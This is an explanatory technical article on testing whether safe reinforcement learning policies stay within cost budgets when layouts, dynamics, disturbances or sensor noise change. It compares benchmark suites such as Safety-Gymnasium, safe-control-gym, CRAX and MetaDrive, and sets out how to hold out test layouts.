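# Measuring whether safety constraints hold when the environment changes

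## What it means for a cost budget to hold in a changed environment

In reinforcement learning, a robot or program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks the next action from what the robot or program currently observes. In safe reinforcement learning, the environment also gives a cost, zero or higher, at each step for unsafe behaviour. The training algorithm then looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping total cost within a fixed budget. Researchers do most of this training in simulation, where a collision harms nobody, and they usually check the budget in the same simulated environment. They need a separate test to find out whether the policy would stay within the budget anywhere else.

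For example, a small wheeled robot might have to drive to a series of goal positions across a floor with hazard zones. The simulator charges a cost of 1 for every step the robot spends inside a zone. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, so the robot may spend an average of up to 25 steps per episode in the zones. After training, its episodic cost, the undiscounted sum of costs over one episode, averages 24. An engineer then makes the body 30% heavier, moves the hazards to new positions, and runs the same policy with no further training. The heavier robot takes longer to stop, and its episodic cost now averages 31.

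These numbers are invented, but the task is standard. The goal-reaching task and the hazards both come from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used suite of simulated tasks. The limit of 25 is a convention. *ROSARL* (2023) takes it from the 2019 paper behind Safety Gym, the suite's predecessor, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as Safety-Gymnasium's native limit. Using the same limit makes results comparable across papers, but a real machine would need its own.

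### The training guarantee is an average

The formal model behind all this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a distribution of starting states, a reward, a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$ and a budget $d$. For an episode of $H$ steps, a policy $\pi$ has the expected episodic cost

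$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

and the goal is the highest expected reward among policies with $J_C(\pi) \le d$. Ji and colleagues allow several costs, each with its own threshold. Their definition also discounts, as theoretical papers generally do: a cost $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ times its value, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. The choice matters a good deal. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that pays 1 at every step has a discounted cost of at most 100 but an episodic cost of 1,000, so anyone comparing a result with a budget of 25 should first check which sum the budget refers to.

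A CMDP describes one environment. To describe changed ones, write $\xi$ for the environment parameters: whatever stays fixed within an episode but can differ between environments, such as layout, mass or noise level. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, index their simulated environments in this way. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the word "context" for the same idea. (They also shorten "contextual MDP" to CMDP, which is a trap for anyone reading both literatures.) Expected episodic cost now depends on two things, the policy and the parameters, and becomes $J_C(\pi, \xi)$. If training draws its environments from a distribution $\mu_{\text{train}}$, the most that successful training delivers is

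$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu_{\text{train}}}\left[J_C(\pi, \xi)\right] \le d.$$

This inequality does not constrain the cost in environments that $\mu_{\text{train}}$ never produces. If the heavier body never occurred in training, its expected cost could be 26 or 900 without changing the left-hand side. A weak bound exists when the test only reweights the training environments. Because costs are never negative, expected test cost cannot exceed $w \times d$ if the test draws no environment more than $w$ times as often as training did. If crowded layouts appear twice as often, for example, the bound allows an expected cost of 50. If the test includes environments outside the training distribution, no finite $w$ exists, so the bound does not apply.

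The inequality is hardly more informative about a single environment inside the training distribution. Suppose training used ten equally likely layouts, and the policy costs 20 in nine of them and 70 in the tenth. The average is exactly 25, so the policy meets its budget even though its cost in the tenth layout is almost three times the limit. With 200 equally likely layouts, the cost in one could reach 5,000 without breaking the average if the others cost nothing. An episode of 1,000 steps can cost at most 1,000, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any possible cost in a given layout.

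A stronger requirement is that $J_C(\pi, \xi) \le d$ at every parameter value. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) states its constraint for a single value of a hidden parameter, such as friction, as a limit on the long-run cost per step, but the cost objective it defines just before is an average over all the values. A paper can use both forms within a few lines, so a tester has to determine which one a safety claim refers to.

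How far can cost drift when the dynamics are slightly wrong? As and colleagues prove an upper bound for discounted cost. Cost on the real system is at most the average cost in simulation plus

$$\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma} \times \text{(average mismatch per step)}.$$

The mismatch is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the simulator's predicted next states lie from the real ones. $L_C$ measures how sharply future cost changes with the state. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 99 times $L_C$, so a small error at each step can outweigh the policy's margin. This is an upper bound, so it shows only that the budget may fail.

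The same paper reports such failures on two real robots, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The team trained policies in many simulated environments with randomly drawn parameters, a method called domain randomization. On both robots, these policies met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. A variant that adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulated dynamics predict different next states stayed within the budget on both. Each policy had five real trials on the car and ten on the Go1, which is enough to detect a large violation but too few to measure its size. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in simulated diabetes care, where policies that satisfied their constraints on the training patients frequently broke safety requirements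 on new ones.

### The gap and the verdict

The cost generalization gap puts a number on the change. It is expected cost in the test environments minus expected cost in the training environments:

$$\Delta_C = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu_{\text{test}}}\left[J_C(\pi, \xi)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu_{\text{train}}}\left[J_C(\pi, \xi)\right].$$

A positive gap means the policy is less safe in the new environments. Kirk and colleagues define the corresponding gap for reward with the two terms swapped, because lower reward is worse.

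The budget holds if expected test cost is at most $d$, which depends on more than the gap between training and test cost. With a budget of 25, a policy whose cost rises from 5 in training to 20 in the test passes despite a gap of 15, while one whose cost rises from 24 to 27 fails with a gap of only 3. A policy passes exactly when its gap is no larger than its slack in training, $d$ minus training cost. The slack was 20 for the first policy and 1 for the second.

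Slack tends to be scarce because the training objective rewards using it up. When cutting through a hazard zone saves time, a policy can earn more reward by incurring more cost, so the best policy in the CMDP uses the whole budget. Any positive gap then puts it over the limit. A test that reports only pass or fail will therefore make a well-optimised policy look fragile next to one that happened to stop short of its limit. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random can have a gap of zero, and they recommend the gap as a supplement to test performance, not a replacement. Similarly, a policy that incurs a cost of 60 in every environment, old or new, has a gap of zero but was never safe. A robot that refuses to move also has a gap of zero and passes, but it is useless, so reward should be reported alongside both the gap and the pass/fail result.

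### What can change, and how far

"A changed environment" covers at least four kinds of variation, each acting on a different part of the CMDP.

| Variation | What changes | Example | How cost can rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Starting arrangement of the world | Hazards and goals in new positions | Familiar routes now cross hazards |
| Dynamics | Response of the body or ground to an action | Mass, friction, gravity | The robot overshoots or stops late |
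| Disturbance | Pushes or errors from outside the policy | Random forces, noise added to motor commands | The robot is knocked off a safe path |
| Observation noise | What the policy sees | Errors in distance readings | A sound rule acts on wrong information |

With a disturbance, unlike the other changes, the pushes vary from step to step. The environment parameter is their strength, or the distribution they come from, which stays constant through the episode. Observation noise doesn't change the hazards or the physics, so any extra cost comes from the policy's decisions. The boundaries between these categories are partly conventional. Ji and colleagues describe safe-control-gym, another set of test environments, as injecting disturbances into a robot's inputs, states and inertial properties, but the table would count changes to inertial properties as dynamics.

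The size of the change matters as much as its kind. An in-range test uses new environments from the training distribution, while an out-of-range test uses parameter values outside it. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) built this distinction into six simple control tasks, each in three versions. The first version keeps every parameter at its default, the second draws each parameter at random from an interval around the default, and the third draws each from two further intervals on either side of that one. Training on the second version and testing on the third gives an out-of-range test. The study confirmed that out-of-range tests are harder, but it scored policies by the percentage of episodes in which they reached a set goal, and its tasks had no costs. The third version also moves every parameter outside the training range at once,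 so it suits a stress test but cannot show which parameter caused a failure.

Whether a test is in range depends on the training distribution, so the same change can be in range for one policy and out of range for another. The opening case includes both kinds of change. The simulator drew a fresh layout for each training episode, so a new layout from the same generator is in range. Training always used one mass, so any other mass is out of range. Cost rises from 24 to 31 when both change together, so this test cannot show how much each change contributed. A test can also be milder than training. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its method under perturbations of strength 2.0 and tests it at 1.5. The method stays within its limit at 1.5, but this does not show whether it would at 2.5.

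### What the algorithms enforce

Six algorithms recur in the studies of cost under changed environments.

- PPO-Lagrangian takes PPO, a standard method that improves a policy in small, clipped steps, and subtracts cost from reward with a weight $\lambda$ that rises while cost is over budget and falls while it is under.
- TRPO-Lagrangian applies the same weight to TRPO, which sets an explicit limit on how far each update may move the policy.
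- SAC-Lagrangian applies it to SAC, which learns from stored past experience and favours policies that keep some randomness.
- CPO (constrained policy optimization) builds the budget into each update, and aims to stay close to satisfying it at every iteration. It relies on approximations that occasionally produce bad updates.
- FOCOPS first solves for the best constrained update without regard to the neural network, then finds the network that comes nearest to it.
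- CRPO has no weight to tune: it takes a step to raise reward while cost is within a tolerance of the budget, and a step to lower cost otherwise.

All six react to cost only during training. In an ordinary test the policy is frozen, so $\lambda$ has no further effect, however high the cost rises.

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) classify CPO, FOCOPS, CRPO and the PPO and TRPO variants as methods that constrain expected cumulative cost. SAC-Lagrangian in its usual form does the same. A chance constraint instead limits the probability of a bad event, such as the robot entering a hazard at any point in the episode. An almost-sure constraint requires the episode's cost to stay within the budget with probability 1. According to the survey, the almost-sure form usually brings more safety and less reward. A limit on expected cost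 can also limit the probability of a bad event, because the probability of ever entering a hazard is at most the expected number of steps spent in hazards. Holding that expected number to 0.05 therefore caps the probability at 5%, but holding it to 25 gives no useful cap because a probability can't exceed 1.

A policy can satisfy its expected-cost budget and still go over the limit of 25 in many individual episodes, and ranking policies by average cost can order them differently than ranking them by how often they break the limit. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a reversal on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where the method with the lower mean cost exceeds its budget more often. On Ant, another simulated robot, one method breaks the budget in 18.4% of episodes and the other in 35.6%, but the first overshoots by about 12 each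 time and the second by about 6, so the average excess across all episodes is about 2.2 for both. Someone who cares about rare severe episodes needs further measures, such as CVaR at 10% (the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes) or the worst-environment cost (the highest mean cost in any single test environment). In their standard forms, none of the six algorithms trains a policy to keep either measure within the budget.

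## Choosing a benchmark by what it can vary

Most benchmark suites can vary only one or two of layout, dynamics, disturbances and sensor noise without new code. The choice of suite therefore limits what researchers can learn from a test. It also determines what a cost of 25 means. Some suites assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe step, some assign a higher cost the deeper a robot goes into a hazard, and some have no cost budget.

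### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, which became the model for much of the later work. Its three robots are Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane; Car, which steers with two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot can do three tasks. In Goal it moves to a series of positions, in Button it presses a series of highlighted buttons, and in Push it moves a box into a series of target areas. Each pairing of robot and task has three difficulty levels, which makes 27 environments. Level 0 has no unsafe objects and is for debugging ordinary learning. Level 1 has some unsafe objects, and level 2 has many.

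Among the unsafe objects, hazards are circles on the floor that a robot can drive through, vases are fragile blocks it can knock about, pillars are rigid, and gremlins move around and may cross its path. In Button tasks, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. The benchmark environments combine all of this into a single cost for each step, which is 1 if anything unsafe happened and 0 otherwise. A robot that stands in a hazard while touching a vase therefore gets a cost of 1, not 2. The episodic cost is the number of unsafe steps. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a budget of 25 allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe.

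Safety Gym defines the cost but lets the user set the budget. Researchers can choose a value other than 25 without changing the simulator, but they should use the same value in training and testing, because a policy trained to keep its cost under 25 was not optimized to keep it under 10.

Safety-Gymnasium inherits and extends these tasks, and in both suites the navigation tasks start every episode with a new layout. During an episode of Goal, only the goal is relocated, each time the robot reaches it. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, each with a different layout. They trained Doggo for ten times as many episodes. Because object positions vary continuously, a layout drawn for evaluation almost certainly did not appear in training.

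Training on fresh layouts prevents a policy from succeeding by memorising one route, which was the purpose of the design. But evaluation only tests layouts from the same range as training, because neither suite reserves any layouts, or any region of the space of layouts, for testing. The training cost is already measured on fresh layouts, so the cost generalization gap should be close to zero whether or not the policy could handle a different kind of floor plan.

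Ray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not split layouts into training and test sets, but point out that their environment builder makes a split easy to add. A tester can train on a limited list of environment seeds and evaluate on others, which keeps the test in range but gives it a true held-out set. The tester can also make the test out of range by changing the generator, for example by adding hazards or altering the area in which each kind of object may appear.

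Safety Gym's standard tasks keep the robot's body the same and don't vary mass, friction or sensor error. In a comparison of suites, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lists the starting state as Safety Gym's only uncertain condition and adversaries, meaning other moving agents, as its only disturbance. But Safety Gym loads each robot from a model file, which a tester can replace. For example, a tester can make a copy of the Car robot with a heavier body and run the same policy on it.

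When Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium, they changed the model parameters of Safety Gym's Point and Car robots because the originals shook too much. Robots with the same name therefore have different dynamics in the two suites. A policy trained in one suite and tested in the other faces an unintended change in dynamics, and published costs from the two are not directly comparable.

Safety-Gymnasium also adds a racing car and a four-legged Ant, tasks with several agents, tasks in which the policy receives only camera images, and a pair of robotic hands whose finger joints must stay within set angles. In its velocity tasks, simulated runners such as HalfCheetah get a penalty of 1 for every step above a speed limit. The velocity tasks have no hazards or floor plan, so they can't be used to test new layouts, and users have to vary the body, motors or sensors instead.

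For new work, Safety-Gymnasium has better software support than Safety Gym. Safety Gym depends on mujoco-py, which connects Python to the MuJoCo physics engine, and Ji and colleagues report that updates to mujoco-py stopped after 2021. Safety-Gymnasium uses MuJoCo directly. Researchers still need Safety Gym to reproduce older results.

### safe-control-gym

Yuan and colleagues chose much simpler machines and gave users many more ways to disturb them. Their suite has a cart-pole (a cart that must keep a hinged pole upright), a quadrotor drone that moves only up and down, and another that moves in a vertical plane. Each machine either holds a position or follows a path, such as a circle or a figure of eight, and there are no hazard zones to rearrange.

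The starting state and the inertial parameters can both vary between episodes. The inertial parameters are the masses of the cart and pole and the pole's length, or the quadrotor's mass and its resistance to rotation. The user supplies the distribution for each. Using a wider range for testing than for training creates an out-of-range dynamics test without changing the simulator's code.

Disturbances act during the episode and take three forms. White noise is a fresh random error at every timestep, a step disturbance is a constant offset that starts at some moment, and an impulse is a brief spike. The suite can apply any of them to the action or the observation. It can also push on the body from outside, with a force that might imitate wind or come from a second policy trained to interfere.

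Because the settings are separate, a perturbation sweep can change one and leave the rest alone. Yuan and colleagues ran such sweeps on pole length and on motor noise. Configuration files record the full set-up, including the disturbances, so that another group can repeat the test. The paper directs readers to a branch of the code named "submission". Anyone checking its published figures should start there, because later code may behave differently.

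The suite handles safety differently from a CMDP. A constraint is a function $g_j$ of the state $x_i$ and the control input $u_i$, and it must satisfy

$$g_j(x_i, u_i) \le 0 \quad \text{at every step } i.$$

Nothing is summed over the episode, and there is no budget. The paper writes $c^j$ for this function and uses "cost" for the squared error in following the path, which measures performance, so a reader who looks for safety results under "cost" will find the wrong numbers. To obtain an episodic cost, a tester can assign 1 to each step that violates at least one constraint and sum over the episode. Yuan and colleagues report the fraction of time spent in violation, which is this sum divided by the length of the episode. A budget of 25 in 1,000 steps corresponds to a fraction of 0.025.

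Episodes that end early complicate the conversion. In one version of the cart-pole task, the episode stops when the pole tilts past a set angle, so a controller that drops the pole at once has little time to break any other constraint. It can have a lower total cost than a controller that keeps the pole upright but occasionally exceeds a limit. Results need to include episode length alongside cost wherever episodes can end early.

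The original release includes PPO, SAC and several safety methods from control theory, but no algorithm trained to stay within a cost budget for each episode. A tester who wants to examine PPO-Lagrangian on this benchmark must add both the algorithm and the cost signal.

### More specialised suites

Several other suites cover cases that these three leave out.

The Real-World RL suite (2020) starts from standard simulated tasks such as cart-pole swing-up and humanoid walking. According to Yuan and colleagues, it varies starting states and inertial parameters, disturbs observations, actions and rewards, and checks constraints on the state. Its purpose is similar to that of safe-control-gym, but it simulates more complicated bodies. It does not use the programming interface that most reinforcement-learning libraries expect, so connecting it to them takes some extra work.

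Robust Gymnasium (2025) takes tasks from existing suites, including Safety-Gymnasium, and adds disturbances to observations, actions, rewards or the environment. It is mainly useful here for adding sensor or motor noise to navigation tasks that already have a cost signal. GUARD (2023) stays closer to the original Safety Gym design but offers more robots, tasks and constraints. Researchers can use it to check whether a finding depends on one robot body, but like Safety Gym, it has no held-out test set.

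MetaDrive is a driving simulator that assembles road maps from standard pieces. An environment seed determines each map, so a tester can train on one range of seeds and test on another, as MetaDrive's developers did. The agent incurs a cost when it crashes or drives off the road. Of the suites here, MetaDrive offers the most direct way to run a held-out test with an ordinary cost signal.

SafeLife also has held-out environments, a set of fixed benchmark levels separate from the randomly generated training levels. Its world is a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules, and it measures safety by side effects, meaning how much the agent's actions alter patterns that aren't part of its task. SafeLife sets no episodic budget, so its scores can show that side effects grow on new levels, but not whether an agent stays within a budget.

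HASARD (2025) consists of first-person tasks built on ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. The policy works from images alone, and each task has its own cost and three difficulty levels.

### CRAX

The reason to consider the newest suite, *CRAX*, is its speed. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) run both the simulation and the training on a graphics processor. On their hardware, CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second on one task and about a million on two others, while Safety-Gymnasium levelled off at between 3,000 and 20,000. Their full set of training runs took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that the same runs would take close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium. A study of changed environments needs many policies and test conditions, so speed can determine whether the study is feasible.

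CRAX has eight tasks. Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity are based on Safety-Gymnasium. The other four are Height, in which a humanoid walks under a low ceiling; Pathway, in which a two-legged walker places its feet around hazard zones; Lift, in which a six-legged robot walks with some feet in the air; and Reach, in which a jointed arm reaches for a target without crossing hazards.

Each task computes cost in its own way. In Velocity, the robot pays a fixed amount for each step above the speed limit. In Goal and Push, a round hazard that the robot can pass through costs nothing at its edge and most at its centre:

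$$c_t = w \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{distance to the centre}}{\text{radius}}\right),$$

where $w$ is a weight, and the costs of all the hazards add up. With $w = 1$, a robot halfway between edge and centre pays 0.5 for the step, where Safety Gym would charge 1. Tomilin and colleagues use a budget of 25 as well, but in these tasks it no longer stands for 25 unsafe steps. They also made the navigation tasks harder than the originals, and they warn that scores on the two suites are not comparable.

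The standard levels vary neither mass nor sensor noise, and there is no reserved set of test environments.

### Why difficulty levels do not test generalization

Whether a suite's levels test safety in a changed environment depends on where the policy was trained. Level 3 is harder than level 1, but remaining safe at level 3 is evidence of generalization only if the policy was trained at a different level.

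Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm separately on every task at every level for 500 million steps. They used ten training seeds, after checking how much results varied between runs. They then ran the final policies for 128 episodes and called a policy safe if its episodic cost stayed below 25. PPO-Lagrangian was safe on seven of the eight tasks (88%) at level 1 and on all eight at levels 2 and 3.

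No policy was tested outside the environment it trained in. The policy scored at level 3 had trained there for 500 million steps to meet the budget. The three percentages therefore show that PPO-Lagrangian can learn to meet a budget in harder environments, but not what the level 1 policy would do at level 3. If they measured generalization, they would imply that PPO-Lagrangian is safer in harder environments than in easy ones.

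PPO-Lagrangian met the budget by reducing reward. It had the highest reward of any safe method on two of the eight tasks at level 1, but on none at levels 2 and 3. The trade is starker in Ji and colleagues' results for the Ant robot on the Goal task. A PPO-Lagrangian policy trained at level 1 averaged a reward of 21.33 and a cost of 23.60, while a separate policy trained at level 2 averaged a reward of 1.01 and a cost of 0.00. Level 2 is more dangerous, since PPO without any constraint had a cost of 45.30 at level 1 and 165.60 at level 2. The level 2 PPO-Lagrangian policy met its budget by reaching hardly any goals. Each figure comes from only ten evaluation runs, but the small sample doesn't easily explain such a large drop in reward.

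CRPO was safe on 75% of CRAX tasks at level 1, 62% at level 2 and 38% at level 3. This decline shows that CRPO failed more often at higher levels to learn a safe policy in its training environment, but it is not evidence that a safe policy becomes unsafe in a different environment.

To turn levels into a generalization test, a tester would freeze the policy trained at level 1 and run it at level 2 or 3. The policy will run only if both environments give it the same list of sensor readings. Even then, the result may be hard to interpret, because some levels change the world and others change the rule that defines unsafe behaviour. The table sorts six of the CRAX tasks by which of these their levels change.

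| CRAX task | What differs between levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Hazards in the workspace | 4 | 7 | 10 | World |
| Pathway | Largest gap between hazards | 6 m | 4 m | 2 m | World |
| Push | Speed of the moving goal | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | World |
| Height | Permitted height of the centre of mass | 1.30 m | 1.15 m | 1.00 m | Rule |
| Lift | Feet that must stay off the floor | 2 | 3 | 4 | Rule |
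| Velocity | Speed limit, relative to level 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Rule |

In Velocity, the speed limit for the Ant robot falls from 2.62 metres per second at level 1 to 1.31 at level 3. A policy that runs at a steady 2.5 obeys the first limit and breaks the second at every step, although its body, surroundings and behaviour are the same. Its sensor readings do not include the limit, so it cannot detect the change. The added violations would come only from testing the policy on a rule it never learned. Reach and Pathway are better choices for a frozen policy. The remaining two tasks change several things at once. Circle, for instance, shrinks the permitted area and adds hazards.

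Safety Gym has the same problem in a less obvious form. Level 1 of its Goal task contains one vase, which the robot can hit without incurring a cost, while at level 2 hitting a vase does incur one. If a policy trained at level 1 and then frozen incurs more cost at level 2, it may be driving into the extra hazards, or it may be hitting vases as it always did. The suite reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object, so a tester can distinguish the two by checking the hazard cost alone.

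A paper that uses the word "transfer" does not necessarily test generalization either. Ray and colleagues suggest pairs of level 1 and level 2 environments for research on safe transfer, but they ask whether an agent can quickly adapt to new safety requirements, which means further training. In the "safety transfer" experiments of Tomilin and colleagues, PPO first trains without constraints at level 3, and a safe algorithm then continues from that policy, also at level 3. Their curriculum runs train at levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn. In both cases the policy keeps learning in the environment where it is later scored. Such a result would count as a generalization test only if the policy had stopped learning before it entered that environment.

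The CRAX results also show that a task may not test the constraint at all. In Height and Pathway at level 1, no method exceeded the budget at any point in training, not even PPO without a constraint. PPO-Lagrangian raises $\lambda$ only when the policy exceeds the budget, so testing the robustness of its policy on these tasks would in effect test ordinary PPO. It is worth training an unconstrained policy first and using the task only if that policy goes over budget.

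### Matching the suite to the question

The next table compares the suites as released. "Fixed" means fixed in the standard tasks, since a determined user can change almost anything in the code.

| Suite | What it varies | What is fixed | How it measures safety | Held-out test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Layout, every episode | Body, physics, sensors | 1 per unsafe step | No |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Layout, every episode, in navigation tasks | Body, physics, sensors | Mostly 1 per unsafe step | No |
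| safe-control-gym | Starting state, inertial parameters, motor and sensor errors, outside forces | Type of machine, task | Constraints at every step, no budget | No |
| Real-World RL suite | Starting state, inertial parameters, errors in actions, observations and rewards | Task | Constraints on the state | No |
| Robust Gymnasium | Disturbances to observations, actions, rewards and environment | Underlying task | Cost of the underlying task, where it has one | No |
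| GUARD | Layout; choice of robot, task and constraint | Physics | Cost for unsafe interactions | No |
| MetaDrive | Road map and traffic | Rules of driving | Crashes and leaving the road | Yes, by environment seed |
| SafeLife | Arrangement of the grid | Rules of the grid | Side effects, no budget | Yes, fixed levels |
| HASARD | Game scene, difficulty level | Game engine | Separate cost for each task | No |
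| CRAX | Goals or hazards in some tasks; one main setting per level | Body, physics, sensors | Unsafe steps, contact or depth, by task | No |

Only two of the ten benchmarks provide a way to separate test environments from training environments, and of those two, only MetaDrive also has an ordinary cost. With the other eight, testers have to build the split themselves and report how they built it. The suite's version and full configuration belong in the same report, since even a small correction to a robot's model can change its cost.

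The choice then follows from the question:

- **Does the budget hold in new layouts of a familiar kind?** Safety-Gymnasium answers this with its ordinary evaluation. To find out how the answer depends on the number of layouts seen in training, limit the environment seeds, or use MetaDrive if the application is driving.
- **Does it hold in more crowded or differently arranged layouts?** Change the generator in Safety-Gymnasium and keep the list of penalised objects the same. Reach and Pathway in CRAX also work, with a frozen policy.
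- **Does it hold for a heavier or longer body?** safe-control-gym has this built in. For a navigation robot, edit the model file in Safety-Gymnasium.
- **Does it hold under pushes, motor errors or noisy sensors?** Use safe-control-gym if a simple machine is enough, and Robust Gymnasium if the test needs hazards to avoid. The Real-World RL suite covers more complicated bodies without a floor plan.
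- **Does it hold when the policy sees only images?** HASARD, the vision tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and the camera views in CRAX are all candidates. Tomilin and colleagues found that on five of the eight CRAX tasks no method learned a meaningful policy from images, so only Goal, Push and Circle are usable there for now.
- **Does the answer hold across many retrained policies?** CRAX makes the repetition affordable, but the tester has to program any change in mass or noise.
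- **Does the agent do more unintended damage in new places?** SafeLife measures this directly, with no verdict on a budget.

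## Separating training layouts from test layouts

Safety-Gymnasium draws a new layout for every episode, so a tester who wants held-out layouts has to train on a finite list and set others aside for testing. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) compares this to the split between training and test data in supervised learning, with whole environments in place of data points.

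### Three lists of environment seeds

The tester begins by generating layouts from, say, 1,400 environment seeds and dividing them at random into three lists.

| List | Example length | Purpose | When the tester uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Updating the policy and $\lambda$ | Throughout training |
| Validation | 200 | Choosing settings and the checkpoint | As often as needed |
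| Test | 200 | Measuring the final cost | Once |

At every reset during training, the simulator picks a seed from the training list and rebuilds that layout. Setting the seed only once, at the start of the run, makes the sequence of layouts repeatable, but the policy still trains on a new layout in every episode.

Training software usually saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. The tester runs these checkpoints on the validation list and, among those that stay within the cost budget, keeps the one with the highest reward. The tester also uses this list to choose learning rates, penalty settings and network size. The tester then freezes the policy and measures its cost on all three lists, with the same number of episodes per layout. The training figure should come from this final run rather than the training log, because the log was recorded while the policy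 was still changing.

Recording all three costs helps to locate a failure. With a budget of 25, costs of 24 in training, 38 in validation and 39 in the test suggest that the policy learned its particular training layouts. Costs of 24, 25 and 33 suggest that the tester's choices fitted the validation layouts too closely, or that the lists are so short that their costs differ by chance.

Dividing the cases at random also matters. In *MetaDrive*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) imported real traffic cases recorded by the self-driving company Waymo and used 1,000 for training and 100 for testing. Agents trained on more than 100 cases did slightly better on the test cases than on the cases they had trained on. Li and colleagues suspect this happened because people had picked the test cases carefully, while the training cases came from raw data and included some invalid ones. A random division would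 have spread the invalid cases across both sets.

Papers should publish their lists of training and test layouts. Li and colleagues trained and tested on separate maps, but *Vintix II* (2026) reports that the original MetaDrive paper did not specify a split, and so defines its own, with 16 training tasks and 5 test tasks. Without a shared split, two groups can both report results on held-out MetaDrive maps even though they tested on different ones.

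### How many layouts to train on

Training limits only the average cost over the layouts on the training list. With five layouts, a policy can meet the budget by learning five safe routes and recognising from the first few sensor readings which one applies. On a sixth layout, all five routes may cross hazards. With a thousand layouts, memorising routes becomes harder than learning to steer away from nearby hazards. A longer list also contains more rare arrangements. If 1% of layouts have a narrow gap between two hazards, a list of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none of them, while a list of 500 has a less than 1% chance. A policy trained without such gaps has never incurred a cost for misjudging one.

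A single test cost therefore describes only one length of training list. A policy may exceed the budget on new layouts after training on 50 layouts and stay within it after training on 5,000. A curve of test cost against list length is more informative. The tester trains separate policies on 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 layouts, with several training seeds at each length, and plots their cost on the same test list. Each longer training list should include the shorter ones. The plot should also show the training cost, the budget and the reward. The diabetes study by Kwon, Lamp and Feng, with its one-patient training split, corresponds to the far left of such a curve.

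Every policy should train for the same total number of steps. In 10 million steps, at 1,000 steps per episode, a policy can train on each of 10 layouts 1,000 times, but on each of 1,000 layouts only 10 times. Cost on the training layouts may therefore rise with the number of layouts because the policy has not finished learning. If that cost is already over budget, the tester should fix the training before drawing any conclusion about new layouts.

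If the test curve drops below the budget at 300 layouts and stays there, the tester knows roughly how much variety the policy needs. If the curve levels off above the budget, more layouts of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the tester should check whether the sensors give the policy enough information to avoid the hazards at all. If the curve is still falling at 3,000 layouts, the experiment needs longer lists.

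### Lava on unseen maps

Kenton and colleagues plotted an early curve of this kind. Their gridworld is a 5×5 map with one lava cell and one goal cell. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for stepping on lava. Either event ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 50 steps. In one version the agent sees the whole map. In the other it sees a 3×3 window and uncovers the rest as it moves. Training maps and test maps come from the same distribution, so this is an in-range test. The setup has no cost budget. The safety score is the percentage of maps on which the agent steps on lava, and running out of time counts as an acceptable failure.

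The agents learned with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues trained each agent until it converged on its training maps, using nine seeds. Even with 1,000 training maps, the agents walked into lava on unseen maps. When an agent failed to reach the goal, it often ended in the lava instead of harmlessly running out of time. The paper plots catastrophe rates but doesn't give the numbers, so it is better evidence for how the methods rank than for how often each one fails.

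Two additions substantially reduced the catastrophes, even with very few training maps. One was an ensemble of nine DQNs, trained separately from different starting points, whose estimates the agent averaged before acting. The other was a blocker, a classifier trained on the catastrophes that occurred during training, which rejected any action it classified as likely to end in lava. With more than 100 training maps, however, agents with the blocker solved fewer test maps than plain DQN, possibly because it also rejected safe moves.

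Kenton and colleagues then turned to CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs to the right to collect a coin and has to jump over obstacles. They removed every obstacle except lava and trained PPO on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels, with five training seeds for each number. They then combined each set of five agents into an ensemble, either by majority vote or by averaging their action probabilities. On unseen levels, the ensembles fell into lava about as often as a single PPO agent did on average, except after training on 10 levels, when they fell in slightly less often.

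Kenton and colleagues suspect that ensembles worked on the grid but not in CoinRun because of when the fatal mistake happens. On the grid, it comes exactly one step before the lava. The nine networks are trained separately and make different errors, so when one wrongly favours the lava cell, the others can outweigh it. In CoinRun, the mistake is the jump itself, several steps before the agent lands, and the agent can't change course enough in the air to avoid the lava. The ensemble would have to identify the bad jump at take-off.

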